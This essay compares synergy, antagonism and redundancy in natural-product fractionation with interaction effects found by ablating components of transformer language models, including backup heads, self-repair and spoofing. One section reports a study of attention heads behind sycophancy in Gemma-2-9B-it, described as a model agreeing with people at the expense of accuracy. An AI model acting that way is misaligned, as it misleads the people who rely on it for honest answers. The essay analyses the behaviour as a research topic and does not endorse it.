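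The interaction term also depends on the state of the other components. In the earlier example, where a behaviour needs either C or both A and B, the term for A and B is 100 − 100 − 100 + 100, or zero, as long as C is intact. If the researcher ablates C first, the term becomes 100. Butler and colleagues estimate coefficients that, apart from a constant factor, average the term over every combination of the other components, so the result doesn't depend on one setting. In this example the average is 50, from which the researcher can tell that A and B act jointly, but not that they do so only when C is missing.

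### Why losses have the opposite sign

Ablation studies usually report how much the score falls, and this reverses the sign of the interaction term. In terms of the same four scores, the losses are

loss from ablating A = both − B only

loss from ablating B = both − A only

joint loss = both − neither

Subtracting the two single losses from the joint loss gives

joint loss − loss from A − loss from B = −both + A only + B only − neither = −interaction term

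If either component alone is enough, ablating one causes no loss and ablating both causes a 100% loss. The joint loss is then 100 points more than the sum of the single losses, which gives an interaction term of −100. If both components are necessary, each single loss is 100% and so is the joint loss, which is 100 points less than the sum. A joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses therefore suggests redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example in GPT-2 Small, where ablating a group of heads together with their known backups lowered the score by 1.30, although the single losses added up to 0.67.

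When ablating two components together causes a greater loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone, the ablations are synergistic. It would be wrong to call the components synergistic, because together they contribute less to the behaviour than the sum of what each contributes alone.

The way pharmacologists use "synergy" makes the mistake more tempting. An antibiotic harms a bacterium, so it is more like an ablation than a component of the bacterium. Two antibiotics that block alternative routes to the same essential product can be synergistic because the routes are redundant.

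*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports only the size of the difference between the joint loss and the sum, which cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy. The paper looks for a rule that would predict the sign from three pairs of components and finds none. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) separates synergy from redundancy, but its score is the negative of the usual difference in logits, so a reader has to check the sign before comparing its results with others.

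A negative interaction term does not always mean redundancy. Suppose head S raises a score from 0 to 3, and head H lowers it from 3 to 2 but has no effect when S is absent. The interaction term is 2 − 3 − 0 + 0, or −1, but H works against S rather than backing it up, just as xanthohumol works against the oestrogen-like compound in hops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that behave somewhat like H, and call the pattern conditional harm. Single ablations help distinguish the cases, because removing H raises the score, whereas removing one of two redundant heads leaves it about the same.

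### Additive in logits but not in probability

The interaction term also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a logit 4 higher than the wrong answer's. Components A and B each contribute 2 to that difference, whether or not the other is ablated.

| Components working | Difference in logits | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.982 |
| A only | 2 | 0.881 |
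| B only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| **Interaction term** | **0** | **−0.280** |

The components are exactly additive in logits. In probability, removing either one alone causes a loss of 0.101, and removing both causes a loss of 0.482, about 2.4 times the sum of the single losses, so the components look redundant. This happens because probability hardly changes when the model is very confident, so removing the first 2 logits lowers it much less than removing the next 2.

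The apparent interaction can also go the other way. If the intact model is undecided, with a difference of 0, ablating either component lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.119, and ablating both lowers it to 0.018. The joint loss is about 0.63 times the sum of the individual losses, and the interaction term is +0.280. The same two components would therefore look redundant on a prompt where the model is confident and synergistic on one where it is undecided, even though neither has changed what it does.

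Logits are a more natural scale than probabilities for a transformer, because components add their outputs to a running sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the values in that running sum. An interaction in logits therefore means that something later in the network, such as another head or the final rescaling step, depends on the components jointly. An interaction in probability may be due entirely to converting logits into probabilities.

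Choosing a scale means choosing a no-interaction model. Under Bliss independence the surviving fractions multiply, so their logarithms add, and an interaction term calculated from the logarithm of survival is zero exactly when Bliss independence holds. The Saariselkä rule would be just as useful for networks, where researchers use different scales. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) uses a difference in logits to measure the effects of neurons in medical language models, while Butler and colleagues use accuracy when they look for interactions between attention heads. Two heads that are additive on one of these measures could easily interact on the other.

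## When the activity disappears: joint action or another cause

A chemist can run a checkerboard assay only on compounds they already have. Many searches stall earlier, when the extract is active but none of its fractions are. Synergy would explain this, but so would several more ordinary mishaps.

*Anthelmintic Potential of Agelasine Alkaloids from the Australian Marine Sponge Agelas axifera* (Wijesekera, Taki and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. In a screen of 7,616 marine extracts against the barber's pole worm, a parasite of sheep, an extract of this sponge had cut the movement of the worm's larvae by 96%. The team made a fresh extract, discarded the part that dissolved in hexane because it held only fatty material, and separated the rest into 60 fractions by HPLC. The best two fractions cut movement by 38% and 26%. The team purified three compounds called agelasines from those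 two and tested them along with two compounds from other fractions and a fourth agelasine from a library. None of the six significantly slowed larvae at the stage used to test the fractions, though two of them roughly halved the movement of older larvae.

Wijesekera and colleagues suggest synergy, but list degradation and too little material as other possible causes. They had too little sponge left to find out which was right. The deformities also changed during fractionation. The original extract left 80% of larvae curved, the best fractions eviscerated some of them, and the agelasines made them thin. The agelasines were therefore probably not what made the extract work, at least not by themselves. This fits a combination of compounds and a lost compound equally well.

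### What else can make activity vanish

The column is an obvious possible cause of the lost activity, because silica can hold some compounds permanently. Chemists can reduce this risk in advance. In *Bioactivity-Guided Isolation of Stigmasterol from Bursera bipinnata Resin*, the experimenters mixed the dry silica with 10% of its weight in water and left it for 24 hours, so polar compounds stuck to it less. Decomposition is harder to prevent when nobody yet knows what the active compound is.

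Activity can seem to disappear when there is too little material to test each fraction at a high enough concentration. *High-Performance Data Processing Workflow Incorporating Effect-Directed Analysis for Feature Prioritization* reports a wastewater extract that bound to transthyretin, a protein that carries thyroid hormone, at the two highest concentrations tested. None of its fractions showed any binding. The suggested explanation is that several compounds each contributed a little but were too dilute to detect separately. This can happen when each fraction is tested only at the amount present in the extract. With enough material to test every fraction at the same weight as the extract, addition cannot hide the activity, because if doses add and nothing is lost, at least one fraction must be at least as potent by weight as the extract.

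Sometimes the activity that disappears was never real. Caesar and Cech warn that some compounds interfere with the assay, for instance by absorbing the light it measures or by clumping in water. Clumping can also produce false synergy, and adding a detergent reduces clumping.

Nobody knows what proportion of these failures synergy causes. *Interaction Metabolomics to Discover Synergists in Natural Product Mixtures*, the source of the berberine and piperine experiments, raises the possibility that meaningful joint action in natural mixtures is "not, after all, very common". Few papers name specific compounds that act together, but *Interaction Metabolomics* suggests this may also be because the usual methods are bad at finding them. To detect a synergist, an experimenter has to test several mixtures in which the two compounds vary, at doses where they interact, with a suitable assay and an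 instrument that detects both compounds. A typical experiment can therefore show only whether synergy between detectable compounds could explain the observed activity, not whether the extract contains synergists.

### Adding up the fractions

A chemist who has weighed and tested every fraction can at least check whether the activity adds up. Dettweiler and colleagues add together the fractions' shares of the extract's activity and call the total the extract fractional inhibitory concentration index:

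index = sum over all fractions of (share of weight × IC50 of the extract ÷ IC50 of the fraction)

It is the FIC sum with fractions in place of pure compounds, and it needs no experiments beyond those of an ordinary search. A total of 1 means the fractions account for all the activity. Dettweiler and colleagues count 0.5 or less as synergy and 4 or more as antagonism.

The formula needs two conventions. An inactive fraction has no measured IC50, so Dettweiler and colleagues give it the next dilution above the highest they tested, which was 512 micrograms per millilitre. This treats the fraction as slightly active, which makes synergy slightly harder to find. To account for weight lost during separation, they divide each fraction's weight by the total weight recovered, which assumes that the lost material was like the rest. Dividing by the weight of the original extract would assume that the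 lost material was inert.

The choice matters most when little of the extract is recovered. Mathew, Raju and colleagues (2023), in *A Method and Formula for the Quantitative Analysis of the Total Bioactivity*, followed the anti-inflammatory activity of an Australian tree, grey myrtle, through purification by HPLC. Their 17 purified fractions held 2.1% of the extract's activity but only 2.61% of its weight, because the chemists had cut the peaks narrowly to get pure compounds. Compared with the whole extract, the loss of activity would suggest strong synergy, but based on the weight recovered, the index would be 2.1/2.61, or about 0.8. Mathew and colleagues conclude that the compounds act additively, which is reasonable if the recovered 2.61% is representative of the whole extract.

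### The missing activity of hairy pinweed

Dettweiler and colleagues found synergy in the roots of hairy pinweed, *Lechea mucronata*. The root extract had an IC50 of 64 micrograms per millilitre against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, the same as the peppertree extract's. They first partitioned the pinweed extract between three liquids.

| Portion | Share of weight | IC50 (micrograms per millilitre) | Contribution to index |
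|---|---|---|---|
| Hexane | 0.7% | Over 256 | 0.001 |
| Ethyl acetate | 11.7% | 256 | 0.029 |
| Water | 87.6% | 64 | 0.876 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.906** |

Almost nothing is missing at this stage. They then separated the water portion into 22 fractions by HPLC.

| Fractions of the water portion | Share of the extract's weight | IC50 (micrograms per millilitre) | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
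| 8 and 9 | 4.3% | 32 | 0.087 |
| 10 to 15 | 20.5% | 64 | 0.205 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 128 | 0.006 |
| 16 to 18 | 10.8% | 256 | 0.027 |
| The other ten | 50.8% | Over 256 | 0.063 |
| **Total** | **87.6%** | | **0.388** |

The water portion's contribution has fallen from 0.876 to 0.388. Adding the contributions of the hexane and ethyl acetate portions gives a total of 0.418 for the whole extract, which is below the cut-off for synergy.

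The potencies show the same thing without the index. More than half of the water portion turned out to be inactive. If that material had been inert all along, removing it should have made the remainder more than twice as potent, with an IC50 of about 27 overall. Only two small fractions came close. Because those two were twice as potent as the material they came from, a chemist following the usual procedure would have been satisfied with them and might never have suspected synergy.

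The summed index of 0.418 is uncertain because the assay measures in twofold steps. Errors in the 22 fractions partly cancel, but an error in the extract's IC50 scales every term. If that IC50 were 128, one step higher, the index would be 0.84 and would no longer indicate synergy.

The four successive splits in the peppertree search had indices of 0.96, 1.86, 0.55 and 0.69. The second and third both depend on the IC50 of the eighth column fraction, which the team measured as 8. If it had been 16, a single twofold step higher, those indices would have been about 0.96 and 1.11, and nothing would look odd. The index for the whole extract, 0.91 for peppertree, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the intermediate portions. The pinweed index of 0.418 has the same advantage. It also helps that the pinweed extract and its water portion, which should have had nearly the same potency,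 both measured 64.

Lost material is the more serious worry. The volumes and concentrations in the paper imply that the team put 230 milligrams of the water portion through the column and collected 204. The missing 26 milligrams would need an IC50 of about 12 to account for all the lost activity. That is entirely possible, since pentagalloyl glucose, from the peppertree, has an IC50 of 8 against the same species. The index shows that activity disappeared during HPLC, but it would be the same whether the cause was synergy or a potent compound left on the column.

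### Putting the fractions back together

The recombination test separates these two explanations. The chemist mixes the fractions in their original proportions and tests the mixture beside the original extract.

| Why the fractions seemed inactive | Activity after recombination |
|---|---|
| A compound stayed on the column | Still missing |
| A compound decomposed or evaporated | Still missing |
| Each fraction had a weak, additive effect | Returns |
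| Compounds in different fractions act synergistically | Returns |

Dettweiler and colleagues recommend the test but report none for hairy pinweed, so synergy there remains a likely explanation and not an established one.

If recombining the fractions does not restore the activity, something was lost or changed. Synergy is still possible, because the lost compound may have worked only with others. If recombining them does restore the activity, loss was not the main cause, but the chemist still has to show that the mixture does more than the fractions' separate effects would predict.

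*Phytochemical Background Mediates Effects of Pyrrolizidine Alkaloids on Western Flower Thrips*, the study in which recombining *Jacobaea* fractions restored the lost activity, includes a prediction of thrips survival if the fractions did not interact. The experimenters dosed each of the five fractions by the weight of plant it came from, so that it was as concentrated as it had been in the extract, and then multiplied the five survival rates together, which is Bliss independence. They also found that survival across the fractions was unrelated to their content of pyrrolizidine alkaloids, the plant's best-known toxins, although the chloroform fraction held 67% of them.

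An experiment on jellyfish venom ruled out simple addition in another way. *Synergistic Effect of Proteinase Activity by Purification and Identification of Toxic Protease* describes four fractions, A to D, none of which had significant protein-digesting activity. Mixing A with B, C with D, or all four together gave 220 to 270 units of activity per milligram. Because these figures are per milligram, a mixture of inactive fractions should also be inactive if their effects simply add. The evidence is imperfect, because other mixtures gave 110 to 180 units, which did not differ significantly from either the active mixtures or zero, and the column had not fully separated A from B or C from D.

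### Doing the same with a network

Chemists' two checks, adding up the activity of the parts and recombining them, both have counterparts in a network. Extending the first by analogy, a researcher could test every component in isolation, add up the effects, and divide the sum by the effect of the whole. The ratio would be 1 if contributions add, 0 if two parts are both needed (AND), and 2 if either of two parts is enough (OR). Adding up the effects of removing each component instead would give 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

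A total near 1 is weak evidence that nothing interacts, because opposite interactions can cancel. In the earlier example of four heads, an AND gate and an OR gate each supply half of a behaviour. The two heads in the AND gate each score 0% when tested alone and 50% when tested by removal. The two in the OR gate each score 50% alone and 0% by removal. The scores from either test add up to 100%, although every head interacts with another. Interactions could cancel in the same way in an extract with an index of 1.

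The useful version of the second check is the faithfulness test, which runs only the components that the search found. This resembles mixing only the active fractions. Putting every component back would only restore the original network.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both this test and the removal test on a transformer with the same design as GPT-2 Small. The method identifies the neurons and attention channels that contribute most to a single predicted token.

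| Replacement value | Prediction changed when these parts were removed | Prediction survived when only these parts were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average | 74% | 5% |
| Value on another input | 75% | 3% |

Most of the parts are necessary but few are sufficient, as would be expected if they acted in synergy with an undiscovered component. A simpler explanation is that many of them respond to signals from earlier components, which the test had also replaced.

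The 33% in the first row is also less encouraging than it seems. Most of what this model adds to its running sum lowers the logit of the token it eventually predicts. Setting everything else to zero removes those contributions, so the right token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. A separate search by Oskin found that eight components, on a typical prediction, were enough to produce the token with everything else at that position set to zero. Removing the opposing contributions may have helped there too, but it can't fully explain the result, because eight random components did not produce the right token on any of 115 predictions.

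*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, reports the same problem with attention heads. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads called "Near-zero" did best on several languages when everything else was set to zero, yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the actual circuit. The paper attributes this to redundancy or to the removal of interfering heads.

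Networks also have a form of assay noise. Repeating a run gives practically the same numbers, but the result varies with the researcher's choice of prompts. Oskin compared a set of components traced back through their inputs with an equally large set chosen by direct contribution. The traced set preserved 54% of 28 predictions and the other set 32%, but on 150 predictions the traced set preserved 60% and the other 65%. Random replacement values add further noise, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* limits by drawing one replacement per head and using it in both conditions being compared.

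### Damage from the replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablating a component lowers a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to the rest of the network, and only this loss measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may carry information about some other input or conflict with what the remaining components provide.

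To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a constant, trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals. Because the constant is the same for every input, it carries no information about the current one. If another equally uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the task of naming who receives a drink. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zeros, 33.0% as much as substituting averages, and 17.7% as much as substituting values from randomly chosen inputs. At least eight-ninths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore an artefact. Substituting values from a carefully matched input was far better, with optimal ablation doing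 88.9% as much damage.

Spoofing can imitate joint action. Suppose that ten heads play no part in a behaviour, but setting any one of them to zero disrupts a later head enough to destroy the behaviour. All ten appear necessary in the removal test. If the researcher then keeps only the components that matter, the behaviour fails again because the ten heads are all set to zero and disrupt the later head. An AND gate also produces this combination of large effects on removal and failure in isolation.

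The replacement value can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Li and Janson re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand for this task. With the usual replacements other than zero, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less error, which makes the original look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson interpret this to mean that the hand-built circuit had captured most of the important parts and that spoofing had hidden this.

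One drawback of optimal ablation is that its constants depend on which components are in the circuit, so greedy methods such as ACDC would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit. A constant trained on one task can also supply what that task's prompts have in common, as an average does, and so replace some of the computation the circuit is supposed to do. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested whether circuits made the same mistakes as the full model. The benefit of optimal constants varied with the circuit and the task, and a closer match to the model's overall predictions did not guarantee a match on its errors.

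Replacing a component's value with one it produces on another input can still put the model in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for this. Suppose two neurons' values always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and are (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another. Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and never occurs naturally, although each value does on its own. The proof covers nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the neurons' axes, and the paper also reports unnatural states of this kind in three widely used intervention methods.

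Many of these departures are harmless because they may not affect what later layers compute. The harmful ones activate pathways that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which such a pathway produced the behaviour the researcher hoped to see. Spoofing can therefore make a part look sufficient as well as necessary.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a check for this. It records the normal range of each component's output and flags replacement values more than 2 units from the average, on a scale adjusted for their usual variation. It treats a flagged value as a problem if the effect is at least 10% of the original score difference. On the formula given, an ordinary output with 64 independent dimensions lies about 8 units from the average, so a limit of 2 would flag almost everything.

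An easier precaution is to repeat the ablation with different replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this for a model that had seen sums whose answers were all one too high and had learned to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads found by the search reduced the model's accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the example. If the ablation had just put the model in an abnormal state, it would probably not have returned to correct arithmetic, so this is good evidence that the heads do what the search suggested.

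The strictest version of the test allows a component's value to be replaced with any value it took during training, which should make no difference if the component is irrelevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this test was much harder for circuits to pass than one that replaces values with their averages, even in models trained to have unusually simple connections.

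### A saturated score, or the wrong unit

A search can also stall because the score has stopped responding, as the probability of the right answer does when a model is very confident. Pushing a component too far has a similar effect. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved the neurons behind a true-or-false verdict towards their values on the opposite statement, and other units responded roughly in proportion. When they pushed the neurons past those values, the response levelled off. Measuring the difference in logits and keeping the component within its natural range avoids much of the problem.

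The choice of unit is harder to get right. The AND version of Chen and colleagues' tiny transformer responds only to the sum of its two heads' outputs, and the interaction term correctly shows synergy between the heads. A researcher who treats the sum as a single unit will find that it accounts for all of the behaviour, with no interaction. Some of the methods that Grant and colleagues examine search for such combinations, on the assumption that a network's natural units are directions across many neurons. Synergy between neurons may then mean only that the researcher has split one unit in two. Chemists do not face this ambiguity with berberine and piperine, which are separate molecules however anyone describes the mixture.

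## Joint action and compensation measured in language models

Interpretability researchers first noticed joint action in language models when they removed a component that seemed important and the behaviour survived, which suggested that another part of the model had compensated. Most later experiments study this compensation, and only a few measure the effect of removing two chosen parts together.

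### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the person who receives a drink, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads in 2022, some later heads, which they called backup heads, began copying the name instead, and the heads that normally lower the right name's logit lowered it less. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not come to depend on any one of them.

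McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a larger model, with 32 layers and seven billion parameters, that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore cannot be the general cause. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named baseball player plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputes the later layers.

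For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the preferred token's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering that logit, now lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together made up about 70% of the loss, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of only about 0.6.

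The name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, fits only part of the result. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks suppressing the output less, and no attention layer took over. They removed whole attention layers, each containing many heads, so they could not tell which heads were compensating for which.

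### Repair is noisy and has several causes

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, using ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on a logit that is not lost when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

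Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

One cause of compensation is a rescaling step, which has this effect even if no other component changes its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final running sum by a number proportional to the sum's size. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the sum counts for more. Suppose the ablated head supplied 0.5 of the right token's logit of 15, and the smaller divisor makes the rest count for 2% more. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

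Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in Pythia-160M by ablating a head in the last attention layer, where no later head or MLP receives its output. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with values from other texts, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough guide. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

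Another cause is a later neuron that opposes the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and 70% of the head's effect appears to have been repaired. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

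Some heads may also be able to do the same job, with the later ones inactive because an earlier one has already done it. When Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2 Small's backup heads the running sum from before the main copying heads had acted, the backup heads began copying names. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Repair as opposition released

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate were opposing the ablated component all along, and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. They tested this by setting the neurons behind a true-or-false verdict to various doses, where +1 is the original signal and −1 is its opposite.

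At each dose, they took a later unit and swapped its value for the one it has on the opposite statement in the same altered model. The resulting fall in the score for the right verdict is that unit's contribution, which is negative if the unit works against the right verdict. Their proposed law is

contribution of the later unit = own part + slope × dose

The unit's own part is what it contributes when the main neurons carry no signal. In an invented example, this part is 0.5 and the slope is −1.5.

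| Dose to the main neuron | Contribution of the later unit |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0.5 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |

The unit follows the same rule in every row. A researcher who compared only the first two rows might mistake it for a backup, because it changes from unhelpful to helpful just as the main neuron goes silent. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

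A true backup would respond only once the signal fell below some level, while a counterweight would respond linearly to any change in the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines' predictions at +½ and −½. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each unit's range. This counts against a sudden switch, though a gentle curve might have fitted equally well. The fit also needed separate own parts for true and false statements.

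Across the four models, 68 of 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs directly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ among other units.

The model's weights also partly predict the size of a slope. The measure is how well the main neuron's output lines up with what the later unit responds to, and its rank correlation with slope size was 0.73. This supports the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation, although the same measure predicted a unit's ordinary contribution about equally well.

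The law could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. The dose from an ordinary ablation varies with the prompt, so even a unit with a fixed slope would appear to compensate by erratic amounts. Rescaling is harder to dismiss. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, but they had swapped a neuron's signal for its opposite, which need not shrink the running sum, whereas an ordinary ablation usually shrinks it.

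They then applied the method to the GPT-2 Small circuit in which Wang and colleagues had found backup heads. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law, all of them counterweights, and three did not. This is good evidence that much of the backup in this well-known case is released opposition. The evidence beyond this circuit comes from a single task, with the verdict measured at a single token.

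Chemists would call a counterweight, such as xanthohumol in hops, an antagonist. Suppose the oestrogen-like compound 8-prenylnaringenin would produce 10 units of activity without xanthohumol but produces 4 with it. Removing 8-prenylnaringenin lowers the extract's activity from 4 to 0, so the removal test measures its contribution as 4 units instead of 10. Chemists would attribute the 6-unit difference to antagonism, not to repair by the extract.

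The comparison fails below a dose of zero, because a chemist cannot remove more of a compound than the extract contains. Once the compound is gone, its antagonist has nothing to weaken. In a network, a researcher can go further and make the main neuron signal the wrong verdict, and a unit that opposes that neuron then supports the right verdict. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 under these interventions.

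Contributions against the predicted token may be normal in language models. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, these were a median of seven times as large as the contributions in favour.

### Induction heads that share a job

When several heads do the same job, redundancy can hide one head's contribution even if no other component opposes it. Induction heads are a good place to look for this redundancy. When a passage repeats, these heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

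Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this ability in six models. This is not the Wang who led the work on the name-copying circuit. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so a model could predict the second block only by copying from the first. The score was how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. Wang picked the five heads whose attention most resembled an induction head's, then used the weights to identify a larger group of closely connected heads that contained most or all of the five. The table shows how much of the ability disappeared when Wang replaced heads' outputs with averages.

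| Model | Five strongest heads removed | Rest of the group removed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

(A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.)

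Removing the five strongest heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability. The highest figure, from GPT-Neo, is doubtful because removing even a random set of 32 heads from that model typically destroyed 63.5%. Excluding GPT-Neo, the highest figure is 60.8%.

GPT-2 Medium gives the clearest evidence of redundancy. Removing the five heads reduced the ability by 4.7% when the rest of the group was in place, but by 18 percentage points when the rest had already been removed. In GPT-2 Large, the corresponding losses were 3.6% and 6.5 points, so those five heads may not matter much. Wang chose them by where they attend, which doesn't guarantee a large effect. Pythia-2.8B, the largest model tested, lost 41.3%, although Wang describes the larger models as the extreme cases of compensation.

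The group in GPT-2 Small contains both redundancy and dependence. One member, a previous-token head, attends to the token just before the current one and supplies information that induction heads use. Removing this head destroyed only 1.9% of the ability, and removing the 24 other heads outside the top five destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. The interaction term, the sum of the separate losses minus the joint loss, is 1.9 + 13.5 − 72.9, or about −58 percentage points. We would expect this if some of the 24 heads can take over the role of the previous-token head.

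The term changes sign for the five induction heads and the other 25 heads. Their separate losses are 60.8% and 72.9%, and the joint loss is 94.7%, so the term is +39 points. Heads that work in sequence would produce this pattern, because a break at either stage stops the copying. Wang says these parts "overlap heavily", which a reader could easily take to mean that they back each other up.

### Pairs of heads in a sycophantic model

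Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied it by giving Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations and telling it to respond as one of several characters. They ablated six pairs of attention heads while the model played someone who agrees out of warmth. They measured damage as KL divergence, and divided the damage from removing both heads by the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

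| Heads (layer and number) | Sum of single removals | Joint removal | Ratio | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
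| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

These labels are reversed for the heads themselves, because a joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses suggests redundancy. Jain and colleagues instead describe the first three pairs as a cooperative circuit.

The heads in the last three pairs also cannot be backups for each other. Removing two backups should do more damage than removing one, but removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone. Even if both heads were necessary, so that removing either or both did the same damage, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio well below 0.5 suggests that the two removals push the model's predictions in opposite directions and partly cancel.

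A more basic problem is that KL divergence is not an additive scale. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the shift in the model's logits. Suppose two heads do not interact and removing either one shifts the logits by the same amount. If both shifts are in the same direction, removing both heads doubles the shift and quadruples the KL divergence, for a ratio of 2. If the shifts are unrelated, the ratio is 1, and if they are exactly opposite, it is 0. All six ratios lie between 0 and 2, so shifts that simply add, without any interaction, could explain them all. A signed score, such as a difference in logits, would be a better test.

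The effects are also very small. Even removing the ten highest-priority heads together did only 4.4% as much damage as disabling a full layer.

### How common AND, OR and additive gates are

Chen and colleagues counted gates in GPT-2 Small on three tasks: naming the recipient, completing a date, and choosing between words such as "herself" and "themselves". They sorted the connections by whether noising, denoising or both found them.

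The proportions of AND, OR and additive connections found in GPT-2 Small depended heavily on the search method, so none of them can be taken as a fact about the model itself. ACDC, which tests connections one by one, found nearly equal numbers of all three types. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, found far fewer OR connections. EdgePruning, which trains a switch on every connection, found mostly additive ones. It favours connections that have a large effect individually, and a connection in an AND gate gets only a share of the gate's effect.

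The numbers of AND connections (found only by noising) and OR connections (found only by denoising) in ACDC's circuits had to be nearly equal, because Chen and colleagues kept the noising and denoising circuits about the same size. The size of the overlap is more informative. If AND connections, OR connections and those found by both searches each make up a third of the total, each search misses about half of what the other finds.

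Additive gates had the largest effect on the model's output under every search method, while AND and OR gates had smaller effects of similar size. In the task about names, the three main copying heads fed the final output through an additive gate. Each copying head needed input from both induction heads and the heads that steer copying away from the repeated name, so these inputs formed an AND gate. The backup copying heads received interchangeable signals from several steering heads, so those signals formed an OR gate. OR gates mostly joined components in nearby layers, and additive gates tended to span the longest distances.

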